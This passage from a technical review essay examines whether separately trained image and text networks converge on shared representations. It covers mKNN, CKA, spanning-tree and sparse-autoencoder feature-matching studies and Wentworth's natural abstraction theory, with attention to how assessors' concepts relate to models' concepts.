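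The overlap stayed stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the pool as the pool grew. With 15 million candidates, that means 150,000 neighbours, which can reflect little more than broad categories. This is a fair objection to the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis, since the original ten neighbours were also the closest 1%. The rise with skill also depends on how $k$ is chosen. In the pool of one million, it vanished at $k=10$ and came back at $k=10{,}000$.

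Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer, in the original setting. Overlap levelled off among the newer models when they measured skill by questions on science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, but the rise partly continued when they measured it by predicting text or completing everyday descriptions. They compared all of the language models with versions of a single vision model, so the plateau may reflect a limit of that vision model.

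Short captions could also limit the agreement between image and text networks, as earlier experiments had suggested. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions of up to 500 words for labelled photographs from ImageNet. Agreement grew with description length but stopped growing somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, which mostly reflects a few dominant contrasts, image and text networks reached 83–92% of the agreement between two good vision models, but they reached only 51–58% on a measure that compares the rank order of all the distances.

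They conclude that image and text networks share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. One result fits this conclusion less well. Among pictures of the same class, where only fine distinctions are left, the rank-order measure reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, higher than for the whole collection. Part of the disagreement must therefore come from how the networks place items from different classes relative to each other, and the car example captures only some of the disagreement.

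### Trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the Aristotelian hypothesis from the opposite side. They point out that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and uses only the identities of neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. They therefore use a global measure that ignores numerical values, based on the minimum spanning tree. To build this tree, one goes through all pairs of items from closest to farthest and links a pair whenever this joins two separate groups. A tree of $n$ items has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

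After calibration, tree overlap stayed above chance in all 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did. You et al. infer that the networks also converge on global structure, when structure is judged only by which items are connected. But tree overlap and mKNN had a correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, so they may measure nearly the same thing.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares trees that link items by similarity in vision and language models. Each tree always includes the link from an item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the first link that could attach the item to anything. These links made up about 88% of the edges that the vision and language trees shared, but they also make up 84–85% of each tree, so a figure near 88% was almost certain. The links between separate clusters are more informative. Their overlap exceeded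 chance in 93% of model pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it rises with model size. This is evidence that image and text networks share some connections between clusters, but not yet that they are converging on them.

You and colleagues also tested distances. They kept the same shared neighbours and shared tree links but gave each one a weight

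$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two networks' distances for that link, after rescaling, and $\tau$ now sets how much mismatch the measure tolerates. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, along with what the weight does to a single link whose distances differ by 10%.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | mKNN score remaining | Tree score remaining |
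|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 6% | 6% |

At the bottom row's setting, even a 1% mismatch in distance reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and few people would expect a picture network and a text network to match distances that precisely. The change in the trend is better evidence than the bottom row. As the requirement tightened, the advantage of larger models shrank for both neighbours and trees. More capable networks seem to agree more about which items belong together, but no more about how far apart those items are.

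### Stronger and weaker criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from comparing tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. Networks that agree on all distances between items also agree on the order of those distances from smallest to largest. That order determines how each item ranks all the others, which determines each item's $k$ nearest neighbours. Agreement on the full order also guarantees identical spanning trees, but neither trees nor neighbour lists determine the other. In Huh and colleagues' idealised proof, the networks agree on all distances, which meets the strongest test here, but their experiments use mKNN, one of the weakest.

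Two networks could disagree mildly, ranking all the distances in the same order but with one stretching or compressing the other's scale. Shi and colleagues checked for this by fitting one network's distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any rising curve. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. So image and text networks order the distances differently, which rescaling can't correct.

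Shi and colleagues also include the size of the test set in their ordering, which they call a lattice. With $k$ fixed, a larger set brings the tenth neighbour closer, so mKNN becomes a finer test. They measured this on captioned photographs, enlarging the set from 256 to 16,384 items. Overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling. It fell by about 14% per doubling for pairs of vision models and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported at least partly to this change of scale. This helps explain the falling scores, but lower overlap on a finer test is still evidence that image and text networks disagree about fine detail. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis on this point.

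Their more fundamental criticism of the calibration result is that the threshold may reflect quite different layers from those that produced the best true match. When the score is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores are maxima too, so the threshold ends up near the highest chance level among the layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has 0.60 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model now looks less aligned, although its best match may have come from layers where chance scores are low.

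This appears to happen in practice. Across the LLaMA family, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. Calibration also removed or weakened the trend in BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA, but not in Pythia, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and calibrated the scores there, the CKA trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

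That conclusion seems right, although their explanation is incomplete. They had predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA trend, but this reversed the LLaMA trend as well. Some families contain only three model sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The groups also disagree about a version of CKA built to have a chance score of zero. In Gröger and colleagues' data, calibration reduced its correlation with skill from 0.65 to about zero, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration hardly changed its trend in any family. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues looked across all model pairs, while Shi and colleagues looked within families.

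Another of their checks affects mKNN, whose rise with skill had so far held up at the original scale. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values in each representation before comparing them. Without this step, the correlation between model size and mKNN at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models fell from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00. This result covers one model family at one depth, and capping outliers may well be the better choice. Still, a trend that can reverse when a routine processing step is dropped supports convergence less strongly than its stability under calibration suggests.

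| Study | What the two networks have to agree on | Main result for image and text networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Global layout or nearest neighbours, after shuffling | The rise with skill mostly disappears for layout and remains for neighbours |
| Koepke and colleagues | Nearest neighbours among up to 15 million items | Agreement collapses at $k=10$ and is stable at 1% of the pool |
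| You and colleagues | Neighbours and tree links, with or without distances | Both beat chance, but the rise with size fades when distances count |
| Shi and colleagues | Criteria from all distances down to neighbour lists | The studies test different criteria, and global convergence is still open |

### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours might match when distances don't. They suppose that every item has a short list of attributes and that a representation is roughly a sum of one arrow per attribute. All good networks learn the same lists, but each gives the attributes its own weights. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so they are close together in any such network. How close depends on whether the network gives more weight to "furry" or to "lives with people",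 which varies with design and training.

They tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features. The rewritten versions often matched better across images and text than the originals. In a separate experiment on English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, which suggests that some disagreement is noise from too little data. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance fully explains why wider networks score higher. More dimensions leave more room to separate the directions for different attributes, so some of the benefit of width could be real.

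Most of this evidence concerns images and text, and other comparisons give different results. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight language models agree strongly on global layout and less well on local neighbourhoods, almost the reverse of the Aristotelian pattern. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when directions inside the networks are compared by their effect on the output. A rotation preserves every distance, so this would meet a strong criterion for agreement, though the agreement concerns effects on outputs rather than how networks encode their inputs.

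Even shared geometry may not be enough for practical use. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) examined 36 models on astronomical data and found shared geometry to be widespread. It treats separately the question of whether a predictor of a physical quantity fitted on one sky survey also works on another.

At most, these results show that separately trained image and text networks put the same things in the same broad neighbourhoods far more often than expected by chance, and that in the original experiment this agreement was higher among more capable models, at least with the original processing. The networks mostly differ in which of many similar items they place closest together, and the distances between items don't match closely. We don't yet know whether their overall layouts are converging.

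## Whether different networks learn the same features

Two networks can place the same items close together for different reasons. One might put a dog near a wolf because both have fur, and another because both have long snouts. Comparing neighbours can't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters when someone applies a word to new examples, since a shaved dog might stay near the wolf in only one of the networks. Bangachev and colleagues suggested that good networks learn the same attributes and differ only in how they weight them. To check this, researchers have to look at single features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) that responds to one recognisable property.

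### The universality claim

The idea that networks share features is older than the platonic representation hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one unit detects cars by combining wheel features from the lower part of its field of view with window features from the upper part. If universality holds, an explanation of one network gives researchers a good start on the next, so they don't have to begin again with every new model.

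Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found units that respond to curves in four vision architectures, along with units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail. These are simple features from early layers, useful to almost any system that has to find the edges of objects. They also pointed out that more complex features are harder to match between networks. A unit that detects fur texture and a unit that detects a dog's body would be active on mostly the same photographs, so a high correlation between units in two networks doesn't prove that they are the same feature.

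### Networks that share a method but not their features

Researchers can get around this difficulty by studying tasks so small that they can work out the network's whole calculation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this in *A Toy Model of Universality* and split the universality claim in two. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they learn solutions from a common family, but that which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

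Their tasks came from group theory, the mathematics of operations that one can carry out one after another. A simple case is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 + 60 = 7. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and has to output the right $c$. Earlier work had found that networks solve this with rotations. The network turns $a$ into a rotation by the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, does the same for $b$, and combines the two. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

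$$\cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct.

This works for any whole number $k$ from 1 to 56, but the features depend on which one the network uses. With $k=1$, the number 10 sits between 9 and 11 on the circle. With $k=5$, it sits between 55 and 78, because multiplying 55, 10 and 78 by five gives 49, 50 and 51 on this clock. Two networks with these frequencies would give the same answers but place different numbers next to each other. In practice a network combines several frequencies. Since 113 is prime, no frequency is better than another, so the task doesn't determine which ones a network uses.

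Chughtai and colleagues showed that the method extends to every finite group if matrices replace rotations. Each group has a limited number of basic matrix types, and a network can use any sufficient subset of them. They trained two network designs on seven groups, with four random seeds (starting points) for each. All the networks used the method, but with different matrix types.

The clearest case was the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, on which the researchers trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most networks used two matrix types, but some used more. The most common were a type that tracks only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps and a type made of 4×4 matrices. One type never appeared. The networks were therefore biased towards certain types, but simplicity alone doesn't explain the bias. Another 4×4 type appeared less often,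 even though it was about as complex and gave slightly better performance for weights of the same size.

This is good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, at least in tiny networks. What larger networks learn may be less arbitrary. Group operations have several exact solutions, and a small network needs to learn only some of them. A language model benefits from learning almost any property of text, so there is less room for models to differ in what they learn. But size doesn't guarantee this, since the transformers in these experiments had more parameters than the simpler networks and consistently learned fewer matrix types.

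### How a sparse autoencoder yields features

Nobody can work out a language model's whole calculation in this way, and its features are hard to find by looking at single units. Even in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Networks seem to fit in more features through superposition, which means spreading each feature over many units so that every unit takes part in several features.

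A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo it. Its encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and calculates a strength $z_i$ for each feature $i$ in a large dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping nearly all of the strengths at zero. The common TopK version simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. For Pythia-160M, a small language model whose vectors have 768 entries, a typical dictionary has 32,768 features. People don't specify these features in advance. They label them afterwards, usually by having another language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common.

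### Pairing the features of two models

Features come out of an SAE in no particular order, so feature 512 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 512 in another. Before comparing two models, researchers have to match their features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), and cases where several features shared one partner.

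They then tested whether the paired features are arranged similarly in the two models, using two measures on the feature directions $e_i$. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds combinations of directions in each space that correlate best with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. It tolerates rotation and considerable stretching. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is stricter, because it computes the distance between every two features within a model and checks whether the ranking of these distances is similar in both models. They shuffled the pairs randomly to get the chance score.

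Agreement was highest between middle layers. For one such pair, from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its chance score of about 0.0004. The results for whole representations were similar, in that networks matched better in broad arrangement than in distances.

Lan and colleagues also picked out features that respond to words from a single subject, such as "rage" for emotions. The table gives SVCCA scores for two pairs of models, with scores for shuffled pairs in brackets.

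| Subject | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

All of these beat chance except countries in the Gemma pair, where the evidence was too weak to tell. Some groups were small, with only 24 emotion features in the Pythia comparison.

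The main caveat is that only 10–30% of feature pairs survived the filters in most comparisons. The scores therefore show that features which respond to the same words tend to be arranged alike, but provide little evidence about the other features. The models were also closely related, since the pairing method needs two models that split text into the same tokens. Yet two versions of Llama, compared at one late layer, kept just 7% of their pairs and reached an SVCCA of 0.3. It would be surprising if such similar models had so few features in common, so the low figures may be due to their SAEs, which differed in type and dictionary size.

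### One network, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the same features when the model stays fixed. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

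Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The algorithm had paired it with a feature that responded to fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages.

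Both dictionaries described the same network, so none of this mismatch can come from a difference between models. A poor match between the dictionaries of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ. It should be compared with the match between two dictionaries for the same network, just as a raw similarity score should be compared with chance. If two dictionaries for the same network share 42% of their features, then 40% between two networks is close to the best result to expect from that method.

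The choice of SAE affects the maximum overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number as TopK does, was considerably more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested both types on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They found that the older type had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK.

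Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the study used a looser matching rule, a different model and a smaller dictionary. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Descriptions of 39% of them mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

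As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same part of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. These divisions can be equally valid, because the same space can be described with axes that point in different directions. To test whether this could produce the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. They gave 80 of them their own directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

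Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the SAEs. Some may still come from the models, as it did in the group-operation networks, where Chughtai and colleagues read the differences from the weights without using an SAE. Current matching methods can't measure how much comes from each. They are more informative about features that recur in every run, and a feature found in only one dictionary should be treated as weak evidence either way about whether the networks differ.

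### One dictionary for several models

Another approach trains a single dictionary on several models at once, which avoids the need for pairing. Thasarathan and colleagues did this for vision models in 2025 and called the results universal SAEs. For each batch of training data, the SAE computes feature strengths from one randomly chosen model's activations and must use them to reconstruct the activations of all the models.

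In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) developed a version for language models and trained it on four from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with roughly a billion parameters. These models split text differently, so the researchers cut it into stretches that end at the same point for all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 512, is meant to refer to the same feature in every model. Half of the time the four models jointly determine which features are active, and the other half a single model does. The SAE has to reconstruct each model's activations both from that model's own feature strengths and from those of the other models.

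When each model selected features on its own, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. A universal SAE that Ognev and colleagues retrained on the same four models explained 76.0%. The strengths of a SharedSAE feature correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features paired after separate training. For the same text, each model selected 128 features, and on average 59 of them were common to all four models.

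Training rewarded the SAE for making the models agree, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures don't show that the models developed the same features independently. A better test used models that had no part in building the dictionary. The researchers froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. When they left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards, it reached 97–98% of the explained variance that its own dictionary would have given. Hunyuan-1.8B, a newer model from another company, did as well with the shared dictionary as with its own. This test isn't fully independent either, because the new encoder still learned to follow the selections of the models used to build the dictionary. But the results make it less likely that the dictionary merely fits quirks of those models.

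Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share features' meanings more than their functions. They scored each labelled feature on how it responds to inputs and how it affects the model's output. The mean correlation between models was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Strengthening the same feature could push all four models towards the same concept, but strengthening features that only detect particular tokens never had this effect.

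### Whether networks use what they share

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, defend a stronger version of this conclusion, without using SAEs. They compared the whole representations of 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. CKA similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer begins to form and 0.274 in the layers after that. Representations were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the reverse was true.

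The high values need caution because the researchers didn't calibrate them. Noise with the width of Gemma-2-2B would score about 0.92 on the 201 hardest problems, and untrained networks scored 0.864 on the full set, while trained ones scored 0.612. Still, the models also shared more nearest neighbours on hard problems than on easy ones, and width doesn't inflate that result. Inflation also can't explain the drop to 0.274, but the paper elsewhere gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on where one divides the layers.

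Usama and Chang then trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to another. The probe was right 66% of the time. When they removed the part of the representation that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a version with more problems. They infer that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The evidence for this is thin, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The probe had therefore found very little shared information, and removing it could hardly have changed many answers. Still, the experiment illustrates the right way to test whether a shared feature plays the same role in two networks, which is to change it in both and compare the effects.

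### What a feature label leaves out

People usually compare features by their labels, but a label summarizes only a small sample of cases, those where the feature is most active. The stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment were active on about 0.44% of tokens, or 4,400 in every million. A labeller who reads the strongest 50 of those 4,400 cases sees roughly 1% of them.

Features in two networks can have the same label but respond to different inputs, and they will differ mostly on unusual cases. Suppose one network has the fur detector that Olah and colleagues imagined, and another has their dog detector. Both might activate most strongly on close-up photographs of long-haired dogs, so a labeller who saw only those photographs would call both features "dog". But a fur coat would activate only the fur detector, and a hairless dog would activate only the dog detector.

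The scores in *SharedSAE* suggest that this problem is common. Ognev and colleagues kept only labels that passed a strict clarity test, about 11% of those in the shared dictionary. These labels averaged 0.98 out of 1 for clarity, but only 0.46 for purity, which falls when a feature also responds to things its label doesn't mention, and 0.28 for faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. Separate dictionaries had similar purity, so sharing a dictionary doesn't explain the low purity score. Even in a dictionary trained for agreement, the models shared only 31 or 32 of their 50 strongest tokens for a typical feature.

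A feature can get a good label even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the resulting features still got labels that predicted their activity well. But few of them reappeared with a different seed, which distinguished them from learned features.

Olah and colleagues used better tests to establish that their units detect curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles, traced the weights into and out of the units, and set the weights of a curve detector by hand to check that it behaved like the learned ones. An assessor who finds a feature labelled "permission" in two models would need similar tests before treating them as the same feature. The useful test cases would be permission that has expired and permission from someone with no right to give it.

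## Natural abstractions: whether the world itself fixes the concepts

Two networks might both have a permission feature because they trained on similar text, or because anything that predicts people well has to keep track of who permitted what. The second explanation would also apply to humans, who have to predict the same world. This is the theoretical argument for premise 2, that humans also have the concepts that models share with each other. Its best-known version is AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many kinds of learner would find useful and adopt.

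### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many other kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

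A gear illustrates the first claim. It consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth thinks chaos explains why so much detail is irrelevant to such predictions. When balls bounce in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can say where any ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer can use only these. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of Wentworth's research programme, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise swamps the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse.

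The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people could fail to notice good summaries of the world or use concepts that don't summarise anything in particular. The critique notes that people often learn each other's concepts from one or a few examples, which would be hard if every grouping of objects were an equally good candidate for the meaning of a new word. But people have very similar brains and senses, so this is evidence that humans share concepts and much weaker evidence that other minds share them too.

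Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, though he expects experiments to show which theorems are worth proving. He planned to simulate realistic systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether it matches anything a person would recognise. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that finds the abstractions in any environment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers, and much of the work it lists is theoretical.

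### Mediation and redundancy

The theory concerns latents. A latent is a quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

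Once an agent knows $\Lambda$, in other words, seeing one observation tells it nothing more about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2),$$

which means that an agent could work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk alone is enough to measure it, and once someone knows it, the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk give no information about those in the other. A less technical post, also titled *Natural Latents*, extends the idea to categories. For someone who thinks of dogs as a category, the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

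Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, but no fact about one brother's height follows with certainty from the other's. The redundancy condition therefore forces $\Lambda$ to be a constant, and a constant can't explain the correlation. An exact natural latent exists only if some value that can be determined with certainty from either observation alone accounts for everything the two have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, so they allow some error in each condition. For redundancy, the error is the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_i$. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

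Neither mediation nor redundancy depends on distance or similarity. This matters because image and text networks disagree about the distances between items even after researchers correct the scores. A definition of concepts as clusters depends on the choice of coordinates, since two colours can be close together in one coordinate system and far apart in another. Mediation and redundancy are unaffected by any change of coordinates that loses no information, but they depend on how one divides the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can agree on some division.

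### A coin with an unknown bias

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 900 heads, she should expect about 900 in the second. But if she had already known that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, she would have learned nothing new about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly.

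It also comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because either batch lets Carol estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. No finite batch could give her the exact value, so the two batches can only agree on a rounded one. The crudest rounding is the median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians differ only when the bias is close to one half. About 6% of possible biases lie within three points of one half, and for those the second median has a nearly even chance of being heads or tails, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

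Rounding loses information, though. If Carol knows only that the coin lands mostly heads, she can still learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first. By a rough calculation, the two batches share almost four bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one. A finer rounding would account for more, but the batches would then disagree about the rounded value more often. Improving a summary on one condition can therefore make it worse on the other, so calling a summary "approximately natural" is not very informative unless both errors are given.

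Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition, which didn't require the observations to fix the latent as firmly but gave weaker guarantees. They later thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one does too. An update to their post on *Natural Latents* withdraws the claim because the proof had a fatal flaw, so the question remained open. Many everyday concepts may meet only the looser definition, so the stricter definition's guarantees may cover fewer of them than the examples suggest.

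### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is about two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and each have a latent that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent also meets the redundancy condition, then it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's. This holds for any latent of Bob's that meets the mediation condition.

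The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can have only one possible value, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For Carol's coin, this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Any agent whose latent makes the two batches independent must therefore come close to knowing which side usually comes up, even if it thinks about how a coin's metal is distributed and has no concept of bias.

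Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's no matter what Bob uses, her latent has to be natural. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition, or he might use $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. As a comment on *Natural Latents* explains, this part of the proof needs the guarantee to hold for every possible Bob. One particular Bob might share Alice's concept even though it isn't natural.

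The guarantee holds in only one direction, which matters for safety words. Suppose Alice is an assessor and Bob is an AI model. If the assessor's concept is natural, it can be recovered from the model's latent. If only the model's concept is natural, people could in principle work it out from their own concept, but the model might lack the distinction that the assessor's word depends on. If both concepts are natural over the same observations, each determines the other, so the assessor and the model sort those observations into the same groups, perhaps under different names.

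This comes close to sharing an extension. The result would be very useful if its assumptions held for the words in a safety claim, but nobody can yet say whether they do. It assumes that the human concept can be recovered from separate observations, and that the model's latent explains what those observations have in common. The numbers in a real network aren't labelled as latents, so researchers would first have to decide which part of the network to test. The result also assumes that the model and the assessor make the same predictions, at least about those observations. A system that predicts better than its assessor must disagree with the assessor about some things, possibly including the behaviour the safety claim is about.

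The theorem also doesn't show how to translate between Alice's latent and Bob's. Alice's could be a function of Bob's that is far too complicated for a simple probe to capture. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

The error bound is an average over ordinary cases, so it can be small even if the errors are concentrated in the rare situations that an assessor worries about most. If the translation gets a yes-or-no concept wrong at random in one case per thousand, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits.

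### Senses, goals and the pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the systems are alike. A robot with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. A tarantula won't form the concept of Bulgaria, even if it is in the room for lectures on Bulgarian history. Honeybees have a concept of the dance that points other bees to nectar, but people learned about it only through years of study. If the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the claim that identical systems think alike.

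The post's main example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but one under pressure to keep its program short would use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the rules rewarded white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square, the agent with the short program would use "rim" and "inner square". The grid is the same in both games, so the categories must come from the goal.

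A defender of the hypothesis replied that systems do need similar environments, but not similar senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as technology advanced. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised agents use only some of them, and those with similar senses and goals tend to use the same ones. A general and highly capable agent needs nearly all of them, because reasoning without them takes enormous amounts of data or computation. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge.

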